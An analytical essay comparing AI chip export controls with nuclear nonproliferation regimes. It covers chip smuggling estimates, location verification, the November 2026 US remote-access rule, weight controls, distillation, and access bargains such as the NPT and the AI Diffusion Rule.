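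The result depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Every 100 chips in known cases imply 125 smuggled chips if outsiders detect 80% of smuggling, and 1,000 if they detect 10%. Epoch's median detection rate of about 25% draws partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may have little in common with chip smuggling. Two unproven cases, involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed, also account for almost nine-tenths of the allegedly smuggled computing power. The agreement between the two estimates is somewhat reassuring, but less so because some cases appear in both.

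Kahn and Horowitz give no figure in their argument about smuggling, but Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide a third of China's AI computing power and only about 3% of the world's. A loss that looks small to the seller can therefore greatly weaken the control. Nuclear accounting is far more precise, but only for declared material. Any estimate of a state's undeclared uranium would be uncertain, as Epoch's is.

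### The allegations about Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. Epoch cites a Bloomberg investigation that found it had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips between 2023 and November 2025. NVIDIA had counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The balance is simple:

136,000 received − 86,000 counted = 50,000 unaccounted for

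The gap is a reason to investigate but does not prove smuggling. Some chips might have been in storage, in transit or at sites NVIDIA had not counted. Epoch's model allows that Megaspeed may have diverted none. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and NVIDIA said in December 2025 that an internal review had found no evidence of diversion, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*, which cites Deutsche Welle.

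The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. According to Global News, the department asked NVIDIA for sales records in May 2025, and NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. American agents and Singaporean police then inspected Megaspeed, and the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation. In November 2026 the two departments promised to prosecute any criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

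Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a *New York Times* report that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments of NVIDIA chips for eight months after the listing. NVIDIA replied that the Commerce Department had permitted shipments to Megaspeed. Singapore is investigating possible false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia. Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI* reports that Malaysia has required a permit to re-export advanced American AI chips since July 2025 and never gave the subsidiary one. Malaysian officials are checking whether any chips left the country.

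The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of highly enriched uranium within one month. Two years after the investigation began, authorities in three countries were still asking where the chips were. They had sales records and had visited the company, but they had no equivalent of the IAEA's routine matching of exports with imports.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A chip can help to prove its own location. A trusted server sends it a coded challenge, the chip returns a signed answer, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers after t seconds is at most

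300,000 km/s × t / 2

away. If it answers a server in Singapore within four milliseconds, it is less than 600 kilometers away and cannot be in China. A slow answer settles nothing, because the network may have caused the delay. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a system with several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already contains secure hardware that could sign the answers. A chip that stops answering would be like a broken seal, which calls for an inspection but does not prove a theft.

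The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a safeguard of this kind for advanced chips sent abroad. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that a House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported on December 4 that congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the annual defense bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

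The committee's version of the bill lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including inspections, although supporters describe the bill as requiring location verification (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). It gives the department a year to impose a requirement and does not force companies to build in tracking or a remote off-switch. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits when inspections should be random or at short notice, as nuclear inspections can be. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, since an expected audit gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare. The department could still require short-notice visits when it writes the rules.

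Chipmakers disputed that the technology was ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports a claim by Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, that NVIDIA's representatives had told him they could track the chips. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not comment. On November 30, however, the company announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the location of chips for US government audits, according to Eastland. The announcement makes the claim of infeasibility hard to maintain for customers who cooperate, but it provides little evidence about tracking chips held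 by buyers who do not.

Another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay whistleblowers who report illegal sales 10–30% of the resulting fines and require a formal investigation of credible reports within 60 days, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026. Whistleblowers' reports could also help researchers improve their guesses about undetected smuggling.

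### Measures that work now and measures that need research

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 measures by how close they are to use. The table gives its ratings for the measures most relevant to tracking.

| Measure | What it can establish | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | Which chips are in a building | Usable now |
| Cloud billing records | Which customer used how many chip-hours | Usable now |
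| Power monitoring | That a site runs a lot of equipment | Usable now, but identifying AI work needs more engineering |
| Workload classification | Whether chips are training a model | Usable now if the operator cooperates |
| Chip registry | Who is supposed to have each chip | Needs engineering |
| Location checks by software | That a chip is near a known server | Needs engineering |
| Counters on the chip | How many operations it has performed | Needs research |
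| Proof of training | That a declared training run produced a particular model | Needs research |

Governments could soon know much more about where chips are, but learning what they are used for will take longer. Classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested them on operators trying to hide their training. The H100 has counters that record its operations, but engineers designed them for debugging rather than inspection.

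The survey cites an estimate that governance features built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. They could spread faster. If the world's computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and every new chip has the features, such chips will provide 85% of the total after two years (1 − 1/2.6²). Chips already smuggled would still lack them.

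The survey argues that these features should leave evidence of tampering, as IAEA seals do, but need not be impossible to break, because physically altering thousands of chips one by one would be too expensive even for most governments.

### Large sites and linked smaller ones

Inspectors may be able to find the largest training sites without data from the chips. A cluster of 100,000 B200s draws 100 megawatts for the chips alone, 25 times as much as the secret centrifuge plant in Union Carbide's 1960 study. Satellites can photograph the construction of such a cluster and detect its waste heat, and the local power company has to know about it.

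Finding a site does not reveal its purpose. Western intelligence agencies knew of the complex at Tarmiya before the Gulf War but did not recognize it as an enrichment plant. Power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and the survey found no published study of how often monitoring it would raise false alarms. Smaller training runs are also much harder to spot. Training BLOOM, a large language model released in 2022, drew an average of only about 150 kilowatts.

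Developers can also train one model across several linked data centers, as Google did with the first Gemini Ultra. Ten 10-megawatt sites look much more like ordinary data centers than one 100-megawatt site does. The survey reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 8,000 times less than Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, so this is weak evidence that a frontier model could be trained this way. But the methods are improving, and the survey warns that large training runs could become much harder to detect within a decade.

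Linked sites still need at least as many chips as a single large one, so a registry with location checks would remain useful even if the buildings became less conspicuous. It would cover only chips whose makers took part, which would probably exclude Huawei's. It would also not show that a customer in China was renting a chip in Malaysia. The November 2026 rule addresses that problem by requiring some overseas data centers to identify their users, Global News reports.

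## Remote access and the transfer of knowledge without goods

Controls on goods leave three gaps. A state denied an input can learn to make it from somebody else's designs and engineers. It can use the input over a network without possessing it, which is called remote access, as when it rents chips abroad. Or, if what others make with the input is data, it can take a copy. Passing on designs, know-how, software or model weights without shipping goods is called an intangible transfer.

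| Way past the control | What crosses the border | Nuclear example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to make the input | Drawings, advice, engineers | Pakistan's centrifuges | Former ASML engineers building an EUV machine in Shenzhen |
| Using the input at a distance | Data and instructions one way, results the other | None | A Chinese company renting NVIDIA chips in Malaysia |
| Copying the finished product | A file | None, because the product is metal | Downloading or stealing a model's weights |

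### The Khan network

In 1972 the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan took a job at a Dutch engineering laboratory that worked for Urenco. In late 1974 he spent 16 days at Urenco's plant in Almelo, translating German documents about an advanced centrifuge. He went to Pakistan on leave in December 1975 and never returned to the job. He had copied designs for two centrifuges and, probably just as useful, the names of the companies that sold the parts. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of attempted espionage, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the summons had not reached him.

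Pakistan built its enrichment plant from these designs. Khan's network then sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya's order, the most ambitious, included complete centrifuges, parts from a factory in Malaysia and drawings of a Chinese warhead. In October 2003 German and Italian authorities diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which renounced its weapons program two months later. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

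By then some of the drawings were computer files. Swiss investigators found centrifuge and warhead designs on computers belonging to the Tinners, a family of engineers who had worked with Khan. The Swiss government destroyed the files, but nobody outside the network knows whether other copies exist.

Libya had the designs and plenty of money, but it had not enriched any uranium when it gave up its nuclear program. It lacked engineers who could make the machines work and was still waiting for thousands of parts. Stolen designs can save a competent buyer years of research, as they did for Pakistan, but the buyer still needs special steel, precise machining and practice. Authorities could still seize a shipload of parts long after the designs had spread.

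### Knowledge as an export

Advice can be as useful as equipment, so since 1954 the Atomic Energy Act has barred Americans from helping to produce nuclear material abroad without permission, even if they send no goods. The guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group cover "technology", which includes both technical data, such as drawings and manuals, and technical assistance, such as training and consulting. They exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research. American export rules also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export.

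These rules had little force in countries without export laws of their own, which is partly why Khan's associates used Malaysia and Dubai. In April 2004 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control exports of weapons-related goods and technology. Malaysia adopted its Strategic Trade Act in 2010 and later used it to require permits for re-exporting American AI chips.

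The chip controls of October 2022 include a version of the rule on technical assistance. American citizens and residents need a license to help certain Chinese plants make advanced chips, whatever equipment the plants use. Some Chinese chipmakers and their suppliers quickly lost American staff. But the rule doesn't bind a Chinese engineer who learned the work at a Dutch company and returned to China. Governments can delay or punish the disclosure of a secret, but they can't take the knowledge back afterward.

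### Why enrichment has no remote users

Renting capacity is common in the nuclear industry. A power company usually buys uranium and pays an enrichment company to enrich it, so it uses centrifuges it does not own. But it must then take delivery of the enriched uranium. The supplier's government can refuse an export license at that point, and inspectors can follow the cylinders of uranium to the buyer.

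In the 1970s Iran lent France $1 billion and acquired an indirect 10% share in Eurodif, a large enrichment plant in France. After the 1979 revolution the two governments fell out over the arrangement, and Iran never received any enriched uranium from the plant. Its share was of little use because France controlled whether the uranium could leave the country.

A training run has no such delivery. The result is a file, and the 500 gigabytes of weights in a trillion-parameter model would cross an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second in

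500 × 8 / 1 = 4,000 seconds

or about 67 minutes. Distance hardly slows the training either, because the chips exchange data with one another and not with the customer. The training data can travel by network or by plane. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, to train a model on about 300 rented servers with NVIDIA chips and bring it home.

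Renting chips gives the supplier more control than selling them, because the customer has to keep paying for access and the operator can end it at any time. Some people who want to restrict China's AI industry could therefore reasonably prefer that Chinese companies rent chips in friendly countries rather than own them at home. However, the operator can't take back models that customers have already trained, and it needs to know who its customers are to decide which ones to cut off.

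### The opinion of 2009

American export law generally regulates the movement of goods, software and technology. In January 2009 BIS concluded that a service letting customers run calculations on a company's computers was outside the regulations because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user," as quoted by WilmerHale. BIS reaffirmed this view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS took a similar view of software that stays on an American server, as long as foreign users cannot download it.

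This was a sensible reading when cloud computing was mainly for email, websites and business software. It became a problem in the 2020s, when the government wanted to withhold the computing itself. Chinese companies that could not buy leading chips could apparently rent them. National Law Review (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, far above their usual economic rank, as companies built data centers there to serve Chinese customers.

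Import figures do not record who used the chips. American cloud companies were building in the region too, and smugglers may have moved some chips on to China, as prosecutors suspect in the Megaspeed case. But renting seemed to be legal, unlike smuggling, so a Chinese company that wanted computing power had good reason to try renting first.

### How the new rule works

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. Its main provision regulates the hardware used to provide remote access. Anyone sending advanced chips to a data center outside the United States needs a license if they know the data center provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. BIS decides on applications case by case.

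The restricted customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore restricted too.

The limit of 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) equals about 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each. Fewer of the newer chips are needed to exceed it: 334 B200s or 223 B300s, according to National Law Review. A group of 758 H100s draws about half a megawatt, not counting other equipment. In May 2025, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts.

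WilmerHale's description suggests that BIS adds together the computing power all restricted companies receive at a data center. If so, 20 Chinese start-ups renting 40 H100s each would together exceed the limit, even though each would be far below it alone. Linked sites count as one data center if they share work over a network as a single system.

But the rule's limit applies to each data center, or linked group of data centers, rather than to each customer. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and stay below the limit at every one. It would struggle to train one large model this way, and if it connected the sites itself, BIS might regard them as linked. Separate clusters would still be useful for running finished models, testing ideas and generating training data.

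### Knowing the customer's customers

An exporter "knows" of a forbidden use if it is aware of a high probability of one. To show that it did not know, it must obtain details of how the data center checks its customers, including whether restricted companies directly or indirectly own or control those customers. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

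The checks also have to go beyond the data center's direct customers. Holland & Knight explains that a company from an unrestricted country could rent the chips and use them to train models for a Chinese company, or to provide models to one. An exporter that has reason to know of this needs a license. A server maker in Taiwan might therefore have to ask an operator in Thailand about the clients of a software company in Dubai.

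This gives operators a strong reason to answer questions, because they may lose their supply of chips if they don't. It protects less well against lies, since an operator that provides convincing false records may keep its supply until somebody compares those records with what its customers actually run. BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export controls, which may encourage those governments to do some of this checking.

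The rule still applies after delivery. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) gives the example of a company that lawfully installs a chip abroad and never moves it. If the operator starts renting it to restricted customers and passes the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within that country, which needs its own license. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to an owner who took no part in the original sale. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that sellers that ship without a license must warn recipients about the requirement.

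Operators already above the limit must get a license by the 90-day deadline of February 17, 2027. The threat of restrictions on future exports should work well on a company that plans to buy more chips, but less well on one that already has all it wants. According to WilmerHale, the rule does not specify which prohibition the license would lift.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems applies only if someone reports the arrangement to BIS and the chips do nothing else. It does not cover systems that generate new content. An online retailer that used the same chips at night to train a chatbot would lose the exemption. The two jobs may look much the same from outside, so BIS will depend heavily on honest reports.

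The rule does not exempt data centers that American companies run abroad, but it seems not to cover data centers inside the United States. National Law Review points out that the text restricts exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and none of these applies to a chip in Virginia. A Chinese company barred from renting 1,000 H100s in Malaysia could therefore try to rent the same number from an American provider in the United States.

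The omission makes some sense because American officials can investigate a provider in Virginia much more easily than one in Malaysia, and chips in Virginia can't reach China without crossing an American border. But a customer can download the same trained model from either place. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify foreign customers and report large AI training runs, but the Biden administration left office without finishing the rule.

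### Did BIS have the power to do this?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority over exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. WilmerHale thinks that BIS may be claiming more authority than this, because the new rule appears to cover a service that foreign companies provide with chips they already possess. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over remote access. That support suggests that BIS did not already have this authority. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law.

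BIS's position is reasonable for new shipments. It has long attached conditions to exports based on what the buyer will do with the goods, and a condition about renting out computing power is not obviously different. Its position is weaker for a chip that left the United States years ago without such a condition, because BIS has to argue that a new rental customer changes the chip's "end use" even though the chip still does the same kind of arithmetic for the same owner.

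Companies may wait a long time for an answer, because the 2018 act exempts BIS's decisions from the usual way of challenging American regulations in court. They may also prefer not to sue an agency whose licenses they need. The Remote Access Security Act would settle most of the question for future cases if Congress passed it.

### Was renting already forbidden?

BIS also claims that some of this business was illegal all along. Controls that took effect on November 17, 2023 (BIS, 2023) required a license for chips going to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. Most companies took this to mean a Chinese company's own data center abroad. In the new rule's preamble, quoted by Holland & Knight, BIS says the phrase also covers a data center where a restricted company is the only remote user, or the main one, with more than 50% of the computing power. BIS advises companies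 that violated the 2023 requirement to report themselves.

The table compares this reading with the new control for three imaginary data centers, each with one Chinese customer.

| Size of the data center | Chips the Chinese customer rents | 2023 control, as BIS now reads it | New control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 1,000 | No license needed (10% of capacity) | License needed (15.8 million TPP) |
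| 2,000 H100s | 1,500 | License needed (75%) | License needed (23.7 million TPP) |
| 600 H100s | 600 | License needed (100%) | No license needed (9.5 million TPP) |

The older control can therefore apply to a small data center that the new one would not cover. BIS can also call the new rule a "logical extension" of the old one without contradicting itself, since the two tests cover different cases.

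Lawyers are nonetheless skeptical. Wiley concludes from the earlier opinions that American controls did not bar remote access before November 2026. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney says more cautiously that the controls "arguably did not prevent" it, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". National Law Review mocks the idea that a ban could have existed for three years without the affected companies noticing.

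BIS's reading is easiest to defend for a data center built and filled with chips for one Chinese tenant. Those chips were "for" the tenant in an ordinary sense, and the 2009 opinion was about selling a computing service rather than supplying hardware for a known customer. The 50% figure is harder to defend, since BIS had not previously announced it. In May 2025 BIS had also warned exporters about foreign data centers that train models for Chinese weapons or military intelligence, which would have been an oddly narrow warning if most large rentals to Chinese companies were already illegal.

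Fear of liability for past conduct could make operators cautious and less willing to share records, even if BIS never brings a case. An operator that applies for a license before February must describe the service it has been providing, which may reveal an offense it did not know it had committed.

### The brief control on model weights

An excluded developer with a copy of a model's weights does not need to rent chips for training. BIS's January 2025 *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule) added a control on the weights of AI models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, but exempted published weights. BIS never enforced the control, and the November 2026 rule deleted it.

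American policy now treats chips and model weights differently. A company may need a license to rent out chips in Malaysia for training a Chinese company's model. But a developer that trains a model in Texas no longer faces a specific license requirement for sending the weights to China, although sanctions and rules against aiding weapons programs still apply.

The loss may be small, because leading closed developers rarely give their weights to customers. Weights are more likely to spread through publication or theft, and a license requirement prevents neither. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, listed 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the building. A license requirement could still have encouraged companies to protect weights they store abroad, and it would have let the government stop a reckless sale.

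The history of encryption gives some idea of what happens when people want to share controlled data. In 1991, when the United States controlled strong encryption as a munition, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting messages. Copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's code as a book, which anyone could lawfully export, scan and turn back into software. By 2000 the government had relaxed most of the controls.

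Frontier developers have a strong commercial reason to keep their weights secret, whereas Zimmermann wanted everyone to have his program. Weight security is therefore more like Urenco's problem with Khan, because the owner and the government both want to stop a leak. But Khan needed a plant and many suppliers to turn his drawings into enriched uranium, while a thief with a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it.

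Chip controls can limit how much a thief uses a stolen model. At eight H100s per copy, 758 H100s can run 94 copies of a large model. That is far too few to deploy AI agents across a national economy, but plenty for a criminal group looking for software vulnerabilities, and a single copy may be enough for someone seeking help with a pathogen.

### Distillation

A developer can also imitate a model without getting its weights. In distillation, the developer sends many questions to a strong model, called the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to give similar answers. The student often learns the teacher's way of solving problems at far lower cost than by trial and error. Many companies do this lawfully with their own models.

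DeepSeek published a well-documented case in January 2025. It used about 800,000 examples, most of which its R1 reasoning model had helped to produce, to train smaller models that Alibaba and Meta had released. The version with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on most of the tests DeepSeek reported. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the student went through them twice, the training took about

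6 × 32 billion × 4 billion × 2 ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP

One server with eight H100s, running at 40% of its peak speed, could do that in less than six days, and no control on large clusters would detect it.

But the student was already a capable model. Alibaba had trained it on about 18 trillion tokens, using roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 2,000 times as much as the distillation. Distillation replaced an expensive last stage of training, but the developer still needed someone to have done the earlier training. Chip controls can still make that earlier training harder, but a developer can skip it if a good open-weight model is available.

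Training a model on the outputs of a competitor's model, known as distillation, usually breaks the competitor's terms of service. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a business customer. Anthropic argued that the episode strengthens the case for chip controls, because distillation on this scale and the training that follows require many chips. Anthropic supports those controls and competes with the companies it accused. Its figures do not show how much the developers' models improved.

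The November 2026 rule would do little about such accounts, because the customer buys answers and rents no chips. The rule also doesn't cover the teacher if it runs in an American data center. The developers who sell access to the teacher are best placed to stop distillation. They can verify customers, look for groups of accounts that ask similar questions, and hide the model's intermediate reasoning, which is especially useful to a student. Each measure inconveniences some honest customers. But a company that relies on distillation has to collect new answers whenever the leading models improve, so a developer that fails to prevent one copy can still prevent the next if it learns to recognize distillation.

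## What excluded states are offered in return for accepting controls

Whether a state tries to work around a control depends partly on how much it wants what suppliers are withholding. Suppliers can weaken that motive with an access bargain, an offer of supply or peaceful technology in return for accepting controls. A bargain lasts only if the state finds it worth more than what it gives up, believes the supply will continue, and sees the terms as fair compared with what others get.

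Value and reliability depend on each other. Suppose the supply is worth V to a state and accepting the controls costs it C. If the supplier later cuts it off, it loses a further L, because it no longer has an alternative. If the state puts the chance of continued supply at p, the bargain pays when

p × V − (1 − p) × L > C

so p has to exceed (C + L) / (V + L). With V at 10, C at 3 and L at 5, the state needs to be 53% confident in its supplier. If it has closed its own plants, so that a cut-off would cost it 20, it needs to be 77% confident. Fairness is harder to put in a formula, but a government may turn down a profitable bargain if it would have to explain at home why its neighbor got a better one.

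### Atoms for Peace and Article IV

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to a new agency, which would put it to peaceful use. That agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957, but most countries got their reactors and fuel directly from a supplier government. The United States signed agreements with dozens of countries within a few years and supplied research reactors to countries including Iran, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. All four had nuclear weapons programs at some point, although those programs relied mainly on plants other than the US-supplied reactors.

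The Non-Proliferation Treaty extended this exchange to all members without nuclear weapons. They promise not to acquire such weapons, and they accept inspections. Article IV recognizes their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information. In Article VI, all members promise to negotiate in good faith toward nuclear disarmament.

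Only about 30 countries have nuclear power stations, but about 190 have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so access to reactors was probably not what persuaded most of them. Many get help from the International Atomic Energy Agency with medicine and farming, and all of them benefit if their neighbors do not build nuclear weapons. The treaty is good evidence that states will accept controls as part of a package, but weaker evidence that access to the technology was the main reason they joined.

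Bilateral agreements set the detailed terms. Under section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act, a country that wants American reactors or fuel must guarantee inspections and physical security. It needs American consent to enrich or reprocess the material, and the United States can demand the return of what it supplied if the country tests a bomb. These conditions last as long as the material does, so the United States keeps influence over plants it sold decades ago.

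### Cut-offs and the fuel bank in Kazakhstan

Suppliers have broken their promises often enough to make buyers cautious. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped accepting new enrichment orders because its plants were fully booked. The following year Brazil agreed to buy up to eight reactors from West Germany, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. In a 1963 agreement, the United States had also promised to fuel two Indian reactors at Tarapur for 30 years. A 1978 US law barred nuclear exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear plants to inspectors, and France eventually took over the supply. The law made sense as non-proliferation policy, but buyers also learned from it that Congress could change the terms of an existing contract.

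The IAEA's fuel bank is meant to reassure excluded states about their fuel supply. It holds 90 tons of low-enriched uranium at a metallurgical plant in eastern Kazakhstan, enough for one full load of a large reactor or about three ordinary refuelings. The investor Warren Buffett pledged $50 million through the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and governments gave about $100 million more. A member can buy from the bank at the market price, without renouncing enrichment, if its supply fails for political reasons, it cannot find another seller and the IAEA has no unresolved concerns about inspections there.

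When the IAEA's board approved its fuel bank in 2010, six developing countries abstained, including Brazil, Argentina and South Africa. Some feared that suppliers would later cite the bank to oppose new enrichment plants. No country bought from it in the first five years after it was stocked. The guarantee may work without being used, or nobody may have needed it, since the commercial market has rarely failed a buyer in good standing. The bank also holds only one reactor load of fuel, which would not reassure a country with twenty reactors.

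### India, the Gulf and unequal terms

The bargain that ended India's nuclear isolation began with an American offer in 2005. India, a nuclear-armed state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection, continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests and sign an additional protocol. The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, so it could grant India an exemption in 2008 only after Austria, Ireland and New Zealand dropped their objections.

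Supporters argued that inspecting 14 Indian reactors was better than inspecting a handful. Critics replied that imported fuel for those reactors would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs, and that India was getting what other countries had given up weapons to obtain. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it. China then built two more reactors for Pakistan, arguing that an older contract covered them.

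The exemption was unequal, but no member left the treaty over it. States evidently tolerate some unfairness when they have other reasons to stay. The damage may be less visible, since suppliers now find it harder to persuade others that the rules are based on principle.

Gulf neighbors have been offered different terms. In its 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel at home, and it has since built four large power reactors with a South Korean company. The agreement lets it ask for new terms if the United States gives another country in the region a better deal. In 2015 the United States and other powers accepted limited enrichment in Iran, which had hidden nuclear work from inspectors. The Emirates has still kept its promise, although Ed Royce, who then chaired the House foreign affairs committee, said the Emirati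 ambassador had told him the Emirates no longer felt bound by it.

Saudi Arabia would not make the same promise, and its energy minister said in January 2025 that the kingdom would enrich and sell uranium. In November 2025 the United States and Saudi Arabia announced that they had finished negotiating a nuclear agreement. Each concession weakens the supplier's position with the next customer and makes states that have already accepted strict terms look foolish.

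Many developing countries complain more broadly that the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts what Article IV promises. The group meets without most of the buyers and has tightened its conditions over time. In 2011 it listed criteria for sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology, including treaty membership and full inspections. Suppliers answer that the Article IV right covers only peaceful use that complies with the treaty's ban on spreading weapons, and that the "fullest possible" exchange does not oblige any country to sell a particular plant. This legal answer is reasonable, but it does little for governments that thought they had been promised technology and now find that the sellers decide how much they get.

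### Does civilian help spread the bomb?

An access bargain can also defeat its own purpose if the peaceful technology helps the buyer make weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann tested this in *Spreading Temptation* (*International Security*, 2009). He collected more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He then used statistical models to test whether countries with more agreements were more likely to later begin a weapons program or acquire a bomb, allowing for factors such as wealth and military disputes.

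Countries with more civilian nuclear cooperation agreements were more likely to start weapons programs, especially if they also faced security threats, and their programs were more likely to succeed. Fuhrmann argues that this is because civilian aid trains engineers and provides equipment, which makes a later weapons program cheaper and more tempting.

Governments that already want a bomb may seek civilian help as a cover, in which case the agreements result from the ambition rather than cause it. Fuhrmann tried to correct for this by modeling ambition and agreements together, but such corrections depend on assumptions the data cannot fully test. Counting agreements is also a crude measure, because one may lead to a power station and another to a few student exchanges. Kroenig, who has also studied nuclear exports, considers help with enrichment, reprocessing or bomb design much more dangerous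 than ordinary civilian aid.

Nicholas Miller, by contrast, found in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that countries with nuclear power programs were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. He accepts that such programs build skills, but argues that they also attract attention and give foreign suppliers something to withhold. Miller studied energy programs and Fuhrmann studied agreements, so both findings could be correct. Help may be most dangerous before the recipient has anything to lose, or when the supplier asks for little in return. Most countries that received civilian aid never started a weapons program.

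### The chemical bargain

Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention resembles Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members may trade chemicals, equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and must not keep restrictions on one another that are incompatible with the convention. Iran and other non-aligned countries have argued for decades that the Australia Group's export licenses are such restrictions. They can point out that the group's members undertook in a 1992 statement to review their controls, with the aim of removing them for countries that fully complied with the new convention, but then kept the controls.

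The Australia Group replies that licensing blocks very little trade, and that Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids members to help anyone make chemical weapons, a rule they can hardly follow without checking their exports. Iran's complaint is more awkward for the group than most, because the group was founded in response to Iraq's chemical attacks on Iranians. India, another longtime critic, joined the group in 2018. A regime may gain more from admitting a critic that can supply the controlled goods than from rebutting its objections.

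The convention has attracted 193 members despite this quarrel. Every member has to give up chemical weapons, including the United States and Russia, which declared the largest stockpiles. Russia reported finishing the destruction of its stockpile in 2017, and the United States did so in 2023. Members also may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the convention, so any country with a chemical industry loses trade by staying out. The nuclear treaty lets five members keep their bombs, so its terms have always been harder to defend as fair.

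### The AI Diffusion Rule's tiers

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the closest the United States has come to a general offer of access to AI chips in return for accepting controls. The table combines details from Trade Compliance Resource Hub with the rule's limits on where approved companies could build.

| Group | Who was in it | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Favored | The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No license for most purchases; large companies could gain approval to build elsewhere, with up to 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country |
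| Middle | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the Gulf states | License required, with a cap for each country; small orders exempt, and separate limits for approved companies |
| Restricted | Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia | Existing restrictions continued |

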